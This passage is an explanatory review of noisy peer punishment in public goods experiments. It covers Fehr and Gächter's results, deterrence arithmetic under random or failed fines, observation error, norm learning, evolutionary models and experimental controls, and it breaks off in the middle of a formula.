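# Noisy punishment and social norms in repeated cooperation games

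## Public goods games, peer punishment and the places where error enters

Noisy punishment is punishment that contains random error. A fine may be larger or smaller than the punisher intended, may not be imposed at all, or may be imposed on someone who did nothing wrong. Experimental economists study it in repeated cooperation games, in which people play for real money over many rounds and can pay to fine one another. In most experiments with fines, punishers see exactly what everyone contributed, and the fines they choose are imposed in full. Punishment in courts and workplaces is rarely this accurate, and a smaller body of work deliberately adds error to test whether fines still sustain cooperation.

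### The game

In a public goods game each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Everyone decides at the same moment. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally, including to those who gave nothing. A member's earnings for the round are

earnings = y − g + a × G

where y is the money each member starts with, g is what this member gives, and G is the sum of everyone's contributions, the member's own included. The last term, a, is the marginal per-capita return: what each member gets back from one unit put into the pot. The game is a dilemma when a is below 1 but a times the number of members is above 1. Giving then costs the giver money and makes the group richer.

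*The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2022) uses groups of four players with 10 units each and a pot that is doubled and split equally, which makes a equal to 0.5. If all four give everything, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each player ends with 20. If nobody gives, each keeps 10. If three give everything and the fourth, a free rider, gives nothing, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and each player receives 15. The free rider also keeps the original 10 and ends with 25. Whatever the others do, a player who holds back one more unit ends the round half a unit better off, while the other three lose one and a half units between them.

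Someone who cares only about money should therefore give nothing. A survey of twelve such experiments, which Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter cite in the study described below, found that players contributed an average of 40 to 60 percent of their starting money in the early rounds. Contributions then fell, and by the final round 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

### Adding fines

Peer punishment adds a second stage to each round. The players see what each of the others gave, and any of them can spend money to reduce another's earnings. The punishment multiplier is the amount the target loses for each unit the punisher spends, and experimenters usually set it at 3. A player's net payoff is then

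net payoff = y − g + a × G − s − 3 × r

with s for the units this player spends on fining others and r for the units others spend on fining this player.

Of the four players, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov, only Dov free rides, so he has 25 units and the others have 15 each. Ana then spends 2 units to fine Dov 6, which leaves her with 13 and him with 19. Dov now has less than the 20 he would have had under full cooperation, but the fine has also reduced the group's total of 70 by 8. The group benefits only if the fine changes what happens afterwards. If Dov contributes everything in the next round, the total rises to 80, and that gain of 10 more than covers the loss.

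Who benefits from punishment depends on whether the same people meet again. In fixed groups, Ana gains 5 units a round once Dov reforms, so even if she is selfish, she might think it worth spending 2 units to punish him. If the experimenter regroups everyone after each round, strangers get the benefit instead.

### What Fehr and Gächter found

Later work keeps returning to an experiment that Fehr and Gächter ran in Zurich in early 1996 and reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). They had 112 students play in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. Every student played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without, and the order varied between students. Ten groups stayed together throughout. In each of the remaining sessions, the computer reshuffled 24 people into new groups every round.

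Their fines did not follow the 1:3 rule. Each punishment point removed 10 percent of the target's first-stage earnings, and the price per point rose as a punisher bought more points for the same person. One point cost 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

If all players care only about money, and know this of each other, theory predicts that nobody gives anything under any of these conditions. In the last round a fine costs the punisher and brings nothing back, so nobody pays for one. The threat is empty, nobody gives, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before, back to the first. Average contributions out of 20 tokens, as Fehr and Gächter reported them, looked like this:

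| Groups | Punishment possible | All ten rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Regrouped each round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Regrouped each round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of the players gave all 20 tokens in the final round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same people gave nothing in the final round without it. Two of the ten groups never reached full contribution and ended at averages of 13.5 and 10.5 tokens. The regrouped players gave far more than they did without punishment, but they never settled on a common amount. Their most common choice in the final round, 15 tokens, made up only 14 percent of decisions. In two further sessions, the design ensured that no two people met more than once, and contributions did not differ significantly from those of the other regrouped players. Only the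 longer working-paper version, Fehr and Gächter (1999), covers these sessions in detail.

The fines closely followed how much players gave. In the fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, while the size of a contribution above the average made no systematic difference. In the 125 cases in fixed groups where a player who had given less than everything was fined, the player gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average. In the regrouped sessions, the figure was 78 percent of 368 cases, with an average rise of 3.8 tokens. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a person who gives unusually little in one round tends to give more in the next, and Fehr and Gächter did not compare these players with equally low givers who were not fined. But the gap between the rows of the table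 is too wide for that tendency to explain much of the increase.

Some players who gave more than the average were also fined. Fehr and Gächter list five possible reasons, taken from a questionnaire after the experiment, and the first is random error. Players could take money from each other but not give it, so every mistake at the punishment stage was a fine. These mistakes added a little noise that the design was meant to exclude.

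The same two economists published a second experiment in 2002, in which cooperation again flourished with punishment and broke down without it. According to *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, this experiment replaced the percentage deduction with a fixed loss for each unit spent on punishment and regrouped people every round.

### Whether fines pay

Higher contributions do not guarantee higher earnings, because fines reduce the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished. According to the working paper, net payoffs in the Zurich experiment began about 40 percent lower with punishment than without. They exceeded the no-punishment level from the fourth round on in fixed groups, but only in the last two rounds when players were regrouped. By the end, payoffs with punishment were about 20 percent higher in fixed groups and 10 percent higher among regrouped players.

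That pattern suggests that ten rounds may be too few. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested the idea in 2008 with groups of three who knew they would stay together for either ten rounds or fifty. Each member received 20 tokens, each token in the pot returned 0.5 to every member, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target, according to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), the University of Nottingham's account of the study. *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, by the science journalist Yong (2008), reports that among the 207 participants, the chance to punish raised contributions by 3.6 tokens in the short games and 9.6 in the long ones. Earnings per round fell by 4.7 tokens in the short games and rose by about 3 in the long ones.

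Those figures can be roughly split into gains from cooperation and losses from punishment. With three members and a return of 0.5, each extra token of average contribution adds half a token to average earnings. The short games therefore gained about 1.8 tokens a round from better cooperation and lost about 6.5 to fines and the cost of imposing them. The long games gained about 4.8 and lost under 2. So most of the difference between the short and long games came from lower punishment costs, because once people expected fines they seldom needed to impose them. The long-game players also gave more and punished less within their first ten rounds, which means that the prospect of forty more rounds was already affecting their behavior. Earnings dropped sharply in round fifty, when no future rounds remained.

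Fifty rounds do not settle whether punishment raises group earnings, though. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that groups often earn less when people can punish, and that earlier designs made it hard to retaliate against a punisher. For *In the long-run we are all dead* (2015), they ran long games with almost no limits on who could punish whom or when, including retaliation. They found no systematic rise in group earnings over time relative to groups without punishment. Retaliation matters when punishment is noisy because a person who receives an undeserved fine has a reason to retaliate that a guilty person lacks.

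Later checks support the broad finding, with limits. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in seven European laboratories with 1,008 participants; the original had 84. In each of thirty rounds, members of twelve-person groups chose whether to play with or without sanctions. Five laboratories met all the preset criteria. In Oxford and Warsaw, people with sanctions did not earn significantly more in the final round, and in Oxford only 64 percent chose sanctions by then. Sanctions cost money at first in every laboratory, as in Zurich. This is good evidence that people can come to choose peer sanctions and that sanctions can sustain giving, but the experiment differs from Fehr and Gächter's because players could reward as well as fine each other, and those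 under sanctions had chosen them.

Published studies may also overstate how much punishment helps cooperation. The review *Punishment* (2019) cites a meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange, covering 18 societies, that found signs of publication bias in favour of studies where punishment works. The meta-analysis also found that punishment raised cooperation more in wealthier, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones.

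### Norms, noise and bias

A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think everyone should. "Give all 10 units" is a norm among Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov if each gives 10 for those reasons. If Dov gives 10 only because a fine of 6 would cost more than the 5 units he would save by not giving, he is avoiding the fine rather than following a norm, and he will stop giving when the fines stop.

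Fehr and Gächter's data offer some support for both. Contributions dropped at once when the punishment stage was removed after ten rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fines had taught a norm that would last without them. The drop is consistent with a norm that people keep only while they expect others to keep it. The working paper also reports the answers of 33 people, none of them players, who imagined meeting a group member who had given 2 tokens. Their median anger on a seven-point scale was 6 when the other three members had given 14, 16 and 18 tokens, and 4 when they had given 3, 5 and 7. These are answers to an imagined case, but they suggest that people judge a contribution against what the rest of the group gives, as a norm would lead them to.

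On this view, a fine makes free riding expensive and tells the person fined that the group disapproves of what they did. A fine upholds a norm only if people can tie it to conduct, and the main question for research on noisy punishment is whether this condition matters in practice. Salahshour and colleagues argue that it does, because random error "weakens the link between punishment and sociality", so that people lose track of what the fines are for. On the competing account, fines work through their cost alone. If a person's expected fine still rises with the amount they hold back, random variation around it should change little, at least for someone who cares about average earnings.

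Testing this requires separating bias, which shifts the average, from noise, which is scatter around the average. If every fine at 1:3 were applied at 1:2, punishment would be weaker but perfectly predictable. If the multiplier were 0 on some occasions and 6 on others, averaging 3, punishment would be as strong on average but hard to predict; economists call this mean-preserving noise. Bias and noise are easy to confuse in an experiment because many natural errors involve both. Contributions in the example cannot exceed 10, so any error in reporting a contribution of 10 makes it look smaller. Random errors therefore lower generous players' apparent contributions on average, much as mistakes at Fehr and Gächter's punishment stage could only produce fines.

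### Where error can enter

When Dov free rides and Ana pays 2 units to fine him 6, errors can enter at several points between the contribution and Dov's understanding of the fine.

A player can contribute the wrong amount by mistake. Suppose Dov meant to give 10 but entered 0. The others see an accurate record of the contribution, but not what Dov intended. Dov ends on 19 as before, but the fine corrects nothing because Dov already accepted the rule. Ana can't tell that the 0 was a mistake. If such mistakes are common, she has to decide whether to fine every low contribution or let some pass, which could let real free riders escape fines too.

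Observation noise is random error in what punishers are told about others' contributions. Suppose Dov gives 10, but Ana's screen shows 0. All four players have 20 before punishment. Ana spends 2 units to fine Dov 6, which leaves her with 18 and him with 14. Ana thinks this is prosocial punishment, which means fining someone who gave less than the punisher. Dov knows he gave 10, so he sees it as antisocial punishment, which means fining someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. In the opposite error, Dov gives 0 but the screen shows 10, so no one fines him and he keeps 25. The two errors do not necessarily do equal harm.

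Error can also enter through the size of the fine. Ana correctly sees that Dov gave nothing and spends 2 units to punish him, but the multiplier is a random number between 0 and 6, with every value equally likely. Dov's loss can be anything from 0 to 12 units, with an average of 6. In about four cases out of ten, it is less than the 5 units Dov gained by free riding, so free riding is profitable on that occasion even though it loses money on average. Salahshour and colleagues built their 2022 experiment around this kind of error. They were partly motivated by the courts, where sentences for the same offence differ from judge to judge. According to one study they cite, young offenders received 136 extra days on average after the local football team lost a game it was expected to win.

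A fine of the right size may also fail to arrive. Failed delivery and random size together make up delivery noise, which is random error in the sanction itself. Suppose one fine in four never reaches its target. Dov's average loss falls from 6 to 4.5, less than the 5 units gained, so free riding becomes profitable on average. The failures therefore introduce bias as well as noise. To isolate the noise, an experimenter would have to raise the fines that do arrive to 8, which brings the average back to 6. If Dov learns that Ana tried to impose a fine, Dov still receives the disapproval without the loss, but if Dov hears nothing, Dov cannot tell whether a fine failed or the group does not mind free riding.

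Finally, Ana's fine can arrive as she intended and Dov can still misunderstand it. He sees that he has lost 6 units, but he may not know whether he was fined for giving nothing this round, for something he did two rounds ago, or for no reason. Fehr and Gächter's players had good information about this, because they saw every contribution in the current round before the fines arrived, and the computer shuffled the list each time so that nobody could single out a player for what happened in an earlier round. However, they never learned who had fined them, and Fehr and Gächter suspected that some fines on generous players were revenge by people guessing who had fined them. What players see besides the fine also matters. The review *Punishment* cites an experiment by Nikiforakis in which people were less likely to respond to a fine by cooperating if they had seen the others' earnings instead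 of their contributions. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found that antisocial punishment is more common in societies with a weak rule of law, and a player who has met enough of it has little reason to take the next fine as a request to contribute more.

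## What theory predicts when sanctions contain random error

### The deterrence condition

Each unit that Dov puts into the pot costs him 1 − a, where a is the marginal per-capita return. Fines deter free riding if holding a unit back costs him more than that:

(expected fine when giving g) − (expected fine when giving g + 1) > 1 − a

If this holds at every level of giving, a selfish, risk-neutral player, meaning one who cares only about their own average earnings, gives everything. In the example a is 0.5, so the expected fine has to fall by more than half a unit for each unit given. Ana fines Dov 6 for giving nothing and would not fine him for giving 10, so the fine falls by 0.6 per unit, which is enough. A group that fined everyone 6 regardless of what they gave would destroy more money and deter nobody, because only the difference between the fines for giving and not giving affects the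 choice.

Fines in experiments can be well above this threshold. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, someone who gave nothing while the other three gave 18 tokens each earned 41.6 tokens before fines, 10.8 more than they would have earned by giving 18. The average fine for so large a shortfall took away about 28 tokens. Fines that large could contain a good deal of error and still deter.

The condition covers a single round and takes the punishers' behavior as given. Noise may also change how much people will spend on fines.

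### Random size with an unchanged average

When Ana's multiplier is random between 0 and 6, as in Salahshour and colleagues' noisiest condition, Dov still loses 6 on average, so a risk-neutral player's best choice does not change. The same goes for any mean-preserving noise, however wide, as long as Ana keeps spending the same amount and nothing caps the largest fines. Some experimenters do cap them, by not letting fines push a player's earnings below zero. Suppose the others together spend 6 units on Dov, who has 25, and one random multiplier applies to the whole sum. Without the floor, the fine would average 18, but any multiplier above about 4.2 would take more than he has, so the floor biases his average loss down to 16.3.

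A risk-averse player, who prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, gives more under noise. If Dov values money by its square root, a common textbook assumption, we can calculate how much more the noise deters him. When he free rides, a fixed fine of 6 leaves him with 19. A random fine averaging 6 leaves him with something between 13 and 25, which he values the same as a sure 18.84. The random fine therefore deters him as much as a fixed fine of 6.16. Giving more reduces both the average fine and its spread, because Ana then spends less on fining him and the random part grows with what she spends. But the noise adds less than a fifth of a unit of deterrence, so it would change his choice only if the fine were already very close to the 5 units he saves by free riding.

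Salahshour and colleagues expect noise to have the opposite effect, based on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, avoid risk when they stand to gain, and take risks to avoid a loss. A fine is a potential loss, so if fines are random, people should be tempted to gamble on getting a light one.

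The arithmetic supports them if Dov measures his losses from the 25 units he would have as an unpunished free rider. Giving everything then means a sure loss of 5, and holding back means a random loss between 0 and 12. If the pain of a loss grows with its square root, so that losing 8 hurts twice as much as losing 2, the random loss hurts as much as a sure loss of 5.33. That is still more than 5, but only by a third of a unit, compared with 1 unit for a fixed fine of 6. A fixed fine of 5.5 would deter him, but a random fine with the same average would not.

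Dov could just as easily measure gains and losses from 20, which is what he would have if he gave like everyone else. Free riding under the random fine is then a gamble between gaining 5 and losing 7. In prospect theory, losses also weigh more than equal gains. If they weigh twice as much, free riding feels like losing 2 under a fixed fine of 6 and like losing 3 under the random fine, so noise makes him give more. Prospect theory is therefore consistent with either a fall or a rise in contributions, and a fall is weak evidence for it unless the experimenter also knows the reference point. Salahshour and colleagues offer prospect theory as a plausible explanation and acknowledge that they did not design their experiment to test it.

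### Fines that may not arrive

In *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, Sousa (2010) determined how often fines must take effect for the threat of them to work. In the model, two players each have e units and contribute all or none of them to a shared pot. Each unit in the pot returns r to both players, where r corresponds to a above and lies between one half and one. Each player can then pay ρ to take l × ρ from the other, where l is the punishment multiplier. The fines take effect with probability q.

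If both players give, each ends with 2re. A player who keeps everything while the other gives has e + re, and loses lρ with probability q. Giving is the better choice when

2re > e + re − q × lρ

which rearranges to

q > q* = e(1 − r) / (lρ)

Sanctions deter free riding when the expected fine, q × lρ, exceeds the gain from not giving, so the threshold for q is that gain divided by the fine, lρ. With e = 20, r = 0.6, l = 3 and ρ = 10, a free rider earns 32 where a giver would earn 24, so the gain is 8, the fine is 30, and the threshold is 8/30, or about 0.27. Fines that arrive 80 percent of the time cost a free rider 24 on average, three times the gain, but at 20 percent they cost only 6. Deterrence would then require a fine above 40, which is more than the free rider has.

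Sousa then tested enforcement probabilities of 100, 80 and 20 percent, but the formula does not apply directly because these groups had four players and a return of 0.4. When the other three players each gave all 20 of their units, a player earned 44 by giving nothing and 32 by giving everything. Fines could take at most the 44, so even the largest fine would deter a risk-neutral player from giving nothing only if it was enforced more than 12/44 of the time, which is again about 0.27. At 20 percent no fine was large enough to deter such a player, and contributions did decline.

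The threat also needs someone willing to carry it out, and a selfish player in a single round is not. Sousa assumes that one of the two players is inequality-averse, meaning that this player dislikes earning less than the other and would give up α units to narrow the gap by one. In the example, a contributor facing a free rider has 12 against 32, and paying 10 to punish leaves both with 2. Each unit spent takes 3 from the free rider and narrows the gap by 2, which is worthwhile if 2α is greater than 1. In general, if each unit spent takes l from the free rider, α must exceed 1/(l − 1).

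The proposition omits two conditions. First, the formula for α holds only if the fine does not leave the free rider with less than the punisher, and with these numbers the largest such fine is 30. Second, the inequality-averse player must want to give even though the selfish partner will never punish. By keeping everything while the partner gives, this player would earn 8 more and end up 20 ahead. A player who loses less than 0.4 units of satisfaction for each unit of advantage would therefore keep everything.

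In this model, uncertain enforcement does not affect the decision to punish, because punishers pay only when the fine takes effect. If they had to pay either way, a failed fine would leave them poorer and further behind. With enforcement probability q, each unit spent would narrow the gap by 3q − 1 on average. An 80 percent chance of enforcement would raise the required α from 0.5 to about 0.71, and if the chance were below one in three, nobody with these preferences would punish.

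Over many rounds, uncertain enforcement could lead punishers to assign either more points or fewer. Forward-looking punishers fine people to change what they do next, so they should assign fewer points as enforcement weakens and fines become less likely to work. Backward-looking punishers act out of anger at what has already happened, so they should assign more points as they repeatedly see free riders escape. Sousa found signs of both motives in the data. If enforcement fell from 80 to 20 percent, punishers would have to assign four times as many points to keep the expected fine the same, so anger would have to be very strong to sustain cooperation.

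### Fines based on wrong information

Errors of observation weaken deterrence from both sides. Suppose that each punisher mistakes a contributor for a free rider with probability ε, and a free rider for a contributor with the same probability. If k people each fine f to anyone who appears to have given nothing, a free rider expects to lose (1 − ε)kf and a contributor εkf. The difference, which is all that deters, is

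(1 − ε)kf − εkf = (1 − 2ε)kf

An error rate of 10 percent reduces the deterrent by 20 percent, and at 50 percent, contributors are as likely to be fined as free riders.

van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017), in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, set up a game in which this matters. Six players each have 20 units and give all or nothing, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 2.4 and shares it equally. Each unit given returns 0.4, so someone who gives nothing gains 20 × 0.6 = 12. A punisher pays 2 to take 6 from the target, and each player sees each other player's decision wrongly 20 percent of the time. The expected fines depend on how many of the other five punish apparent free riders:

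| Punishers | Free rider's fine, no error | Free rider's fine, 20% error | Contributor's fine, 20% error | Difference, 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 18 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 24 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 30 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |

Without error, three punishers are enough, because 18 exceeds the gain of 12. With error, the same three produce a difference of only 10.8, so the group needs a fourth. Three punishers could tolerate error rates up to about 17 percent, and five up to 30 percent. The calculation holds the number of punishers fixed, although people who know their information is unreliable may hesitate to fine anyone.

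If the only error were that free riders sometimes passed for contributors, three punishers would still deter free riding, since a free rider would face an expected fine of 14.4 units and a contributor would face none. Mistaken fines on contributors also create a cost that continues even under full cooperation, when a group without error would stop paying for punishment. With 20 percent error, if all six players contribute and all fine every apparent free rider, each player loses an average of 6 units a round to mistaken fines and pays 2 to impose them on others. Together these losses take up more than a quarter of the 28 units a round that each player gains from full cooperation.

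van Miltenburg and colleagues add that risk aversion should make noise more harmful, since contributors now face a danger of punishment that they did not face before. The effect is probably slight. With symmetric errors the fines vary exactly as much for free riders as for contributors, so a risk-averse player cannot escape the scatter by choosing either one. That is unlike a random multiplier, where giving more reduces the scatter too.

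### The fine as a message

A selfish player needs to know only what a fine costs. Someone trying to learn the group's norm needs to know what it means. Suppose Dov gives 7 of his 10 units and doesn't know whether the others consider that enough, so that he puts the odds at fifty-fifty. Ana fines him if his contribution looks too low to her, but she misjudges which side of the line he is on with probability ε. Dov can work out what to believe after a fine by comparing how likely it was in each case:

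| Error rate ε | Chance of a fine if 7 is too little | Chance of a fine if 7 is enough | Dov's belief, after a fine, that 7 is too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Dov started at 50 percent, so the fine moves his belief by 50, 30 or 0 percentage points. These shifts equal half of 1 − 2ε, so for an undecided player a fine's effect on belief shrinks at the same rate as its deterrent effect. A player with a firmer opinion can learn less from a noisy fine. If Dov had begun 90 percent sure that 7 was enough, an error-free fine would still convince him otherwise, but one with a 20 percent error rate would raise his doubt only from 10 to 31 percent. A second fine, from someone who judged independently, would raise it to 64 percent. Moderate observation noise therefore slows learning but doesn't prevent it, provided people keep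 fining and players know the error rate.

If only guilty players are fined, a fine proves guilt no matter how many other fines fail to arrive. But the more fines fail to arrive, the less a player can infer from not receiving one. If Dov starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that he broke the norm, and 80 percent of fines arrive, then receiving no fine lowers his estimate to about 17 percent. When 20 percent of fines arrive, it lowers his estimate only to about 44 percent.

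If chance affects only the size of the fine, Dov learns as much from the fact that he was fined as he would without noise, because a random multiplier does not make Ana more likely to fine someone who gave enough. But he can no longer judge well how strongly she disapproved. With a fixed multiplier of 3, a loss of 6 means that she spent exactly 2 units. With a multiplier anywhere from 0 to 6, she may have spent 1 unit and had an extreme draw, or spent 3 and had a weak one. If he thinks she was equally likely to spend 1, 2 or 3 units, a loss of 6 should lead him to put 55 percent on 1 unit, 27 percent on 2 and 18 percent on 3, so his best guess is that she was only mildly annoyed.

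This makes it harder to explain how noise in the size of fines could by itself cut the link between sanctions and norms, as Salahshour and colleagues propose. They argue that people who can't trust others to control their own actions may stop treating fines as deliberate judgments. They also argue that an excessive fine can seem unfair and provoke spite, which leads to more fines on contributors and makes fines a less reliable guide to the norm. If players fine those who gave enough half as often as those who gave too little, a fine moves an undecided Dov only to 67 percent, even though nobody misread a contribution. On this account, random size damages the norm through people's reactions to it, and an experimenter would have to measure those reactions separately from the noise.

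### What evolutionary models add

The calculations so far assume that players work out their expected losses, but evolutionary models do not. Individuals in a simulated population follow simple strategies and copy the ones that earn more, so those strategies spread. The models can show whether cooperation survives when nobody reasons about it, although their results depend heavily on the modeler's assumptions.

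Yu, Sheng and Wang (2026), in *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, applied this approach to random punishment. Cooperators in their model pay a cost to benefit their neighbors, and defectors lose part of their earnings with some probability. Individuals copy a neighbor according to how good the neighbor's risky earnings look to them, and risk-averse individuals give the punished outcome more weight. Suppose that everyone in a large population meets everyone else, and that punishment occurs half the time, takes up to half of a defector's earnings and costs the punisher nothing. Their formula then implies that cooperation spreads only if its benefit is more than 24 times its cost. This threshold is 12 for a fully risk-averse population and 48 for one halfway to full risk-seeking. The direction agrees with the square-root example above, but it follows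 almost automatically from the model, in which risk attitude simply raises or lowers the weight on the punished outcome. Less obviously, well-connected individuals matter most. On a star-shaped network, where everyone connects only to a central individual, that individual's risk attitude alone sets the threshold. The model covers interactions between pairs, and Yu and colleagues leave public goods games to future work.

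Noise can even help cooperation get started if it affects people's expectations of punishment but not the punishment itself. Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025), in *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, modeled twenty individuals who can free ride, contribute, or contribute and also monitor others. Contributing costs one unit, and a free rider's expected sanction is a quarter of a unit per monitor, so free riding is the better choice until there are about four monitors. When individuals misjudged the expected sanction, too high as often as too low, the group needed far fewer cooperators for cooperation to get started. This is probably because overestimating the sanction can turn a free rider into a contributor, while underestimating it makes no difference to someone who would free ride anyway. Where sanctions are only just strong enough to deter free riding, however,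 an underestimate can turn a contributor into a free rider.

Two simulations from 2021 suggest that cooperation can survive a fair amount of error. In *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators*, players in repeated public goods games occasionally make mistakes when they give, punish and copy others. Cooperation still reaches high levels, but only for certain sizes of fine. *The evolution of strongly-held group identities through agent-based cooperation* uses exclusion from the group as the sanction and models two kinds of error, misreading someone's contribution and failing to exclude. Under the most robust of its three forms of exclusion, cooperation stays above 80 percent with at least 20 percent error of either kind. Under the other two, cooperation falls towards 40 percent as failures to exclude become more common.

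*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) includes a noise parameter, but it governs how reliably individuals copy better-earning neighbors. Every fine in the model is imposed on a free rider at full strength, so the success of punishment there is not evidence that punishment works when sanctions contain error.

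The clearest result comes from models of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation and withhold help from those with a bad one. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (Murase, 2024) compares two kinds of error in a population that can also punish people with a bad reputation. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, and that punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3.

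In one population, 60 percent of refusals to help are mistaken for help. A refuser therefore has only a 40 percent chance of losing the next benefit of 2, an expected loss of 0.8. This is less than the 1 saved by refusing, so refusing is the better choice. If others also punish people with bad reputations, the possible loss rises to 5 and the expected loss to 2, which makes helping the better choice. Everyone then helps, nobody needs to be punished, and the average payoff is 1, the full gain from help.

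In another population, everyone sees every refusal, but 30 percent of reputations are the opposite of what they should be. The effect on incentives is the same, because 1 − 2 × 0.3 is also 0.4, and punishment again makes helping worthwhile. At any moment, though, 30 percent of people have a bad reputation, nearly all of them by mistake, and the others punish them. The average payoff is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which is lower than in a population where nobody helps. With these payoffs, punishment leaves people better off than having no help at all only when fewer than 20 percent of reputations are wrong.

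Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, extended the comparison to more kinds of error. Punishment also helps when some reputations are unknown, if people assume that strangers are good. It does harm when people who intend to help fail to do so, because punishment then falls on cooperators again. They conclude that punishment still works with poor information when the errors rarely trigger it. Their models assume that the whole population agrees on each person's reputation, which Kim and Murase call a strong idealization. In the six-person game, by contrast, each player saw a separate and sometimes conflicting version of what the others had done.

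## How experiments separate noise from other effects

Suppose an experimenter recruits sixty groups like Ana's to find out whether unreliable fines weaken cooperation. In thirty groups, every fine takes effect. In the other thirty, the computer tosses a coin for each fine and cancels it on tails. Players with reliable fines give 8 of their 10 units on average, and players with coin-toss fines give 6. The 2-unit difference may not be due to noise alone, because the coin toss changed a good deal besides the predictability of the fines.

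### Adding the controls

The coin toss halves Dov's average fine to 3 units, which is too little to deter him, so giving may have dropped because of this bias and not because of noise. The experimenter can double the fines that survive the toss, so that Ana's 2 units take either 12 units from Dov or nothing. Another option is to add groups in which fines are half the size but always imposed, and see how far giving drops there. Sousa did neither, so the low contributions at 20 percent enforcement could be due to weak fines or uncertain ones.

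Doubling the fines can bring the bias back if the rules don't let earnings fall below zero, as with the random multiplier. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each spend 2 units on Dov and the toss cancels none of the fines, he should lose 36 units, but he has only 25. The rules could instead let fines reduce a starting sum or earnings from earlier rounds. Sousa's players received 25 units at the start, but only to cover what they spent on punishing others, and no fine could take more than the target had earned in that round.

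The experimenter also has to decide whether Ana pays for a fine that the coin cancels. If she does, 2 units still buy an average loss of 6. If she doesn't, the same loss costs her 1 unit on average, and people in the noisy groups may punish more only because punishment costs half as much. Sousa, who made failed sanctions free and hid them from their targets, left the multiplier at 3. This keeps the cost of causing a given average loss the same, but Ana has to assign twice as many points to cause it, and a limit on points may stop her.

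Whether Dov hears about the cancelled fine also matters, because the message alone may influence him. Sousa cites work by Masclet and colleagues in which purely symbolic disapproval raised cooperation. If giving falls only when cancelled fines are hidden, the missing message would explain the fall better than the missing money. An experimenter who ran only the hidden version could not tell which one caused the fall.

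Another problem arises if the noise affects what Ana sees instead of what happens to the fine. If her screen shows that Dov gave 0 when he gave 10, but also shows that she has 20 units, she can work out that the report is false, because she would have only 15 if Dov had given nothing. The experimenter therefore has to hide her earnings until later. But then she doesn't know how much she has to spend, and she may fine less for that reason, not because she doubts Dov's guilt. A separate budget for fines, which Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni gave their players, solves this problem.

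The harm from noise may also depend on whether players can follow each other over time. Suppose that reports show only whether someone gave, and that each report has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If Dov gives five rounds in a row, there is only about a 6 percent chance that most of the reports will show him as a free rider. Someone who can follow him from round to round can therefore wait and average out the errors, but can also hold a grudge. Sousa's groups stayed together and each member kept the same number on screen, while Salahshour and colleagues shuffled identities every round. A difference between their results could come from this rather than from the kind of noise. Within one experiment, researchers can avoid this problem by using the same matching and labels in every condition, as Sousa did.

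Suppose that with all of this in place the noisy groups still give 6 units and the others 8. Comparing these sixty groups doesn't show whether noisy fines are better than no fines. To find out, the experimenter needs more groups that play without punishment. If those give 3 units, noisy fines raise giving by 3, which in this game is worth 3 units a round to each player. Noisy punishment then leaves players better off only if the fines and the cost of imposing them total less than that. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, found that access to a standard punishment option lowered net payoffs when players saw contributions imperfectly, even in long games. Salahshour and colleagues compared noisy fines with exact ones but ran no groups without punishment, so their experiment measures how much noise harms punishment but not whether noisy punishment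 is better than none.

Finally, players may misunderstand the odds. After seeing a fine, a person may think another is less likely to follow, which is a version of the gambler's fallacy. *Observed Punishment Spillover Effects* (Dickinson, Dutcher and Rodet, 2015) cites an experiment by Anderson and Stafford in which past punishment lowered observers' contributions. Anderson and Stafford attributed the drop to this fallacy. If the same thing happens in the coin-toss groups, the experimenter may mistake an error about chance for a dislike of unreliable fines. Sousa drew a numbered ball from a bingo cage for each group in every round and did not start until everyone had answered test questions correctly. This makes the odds clear at the outset, but players may stop believing them after three bad draws.

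### Why the group is the observation

These controls isolate the effect of noise on a group, but not on each person in it. If noise makes Ben a little less generous, Ana sees him give less and gives less herself, and Ben then notices.

Battiston, Chollete and Harrison (2022), in *May The Forcing Be With You*, write this loop down. If each of N players gives a base amount α plus a fraction β of what they expect the others to give in total, everyone ends up giving

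x = α / (1 − β(N − 1))

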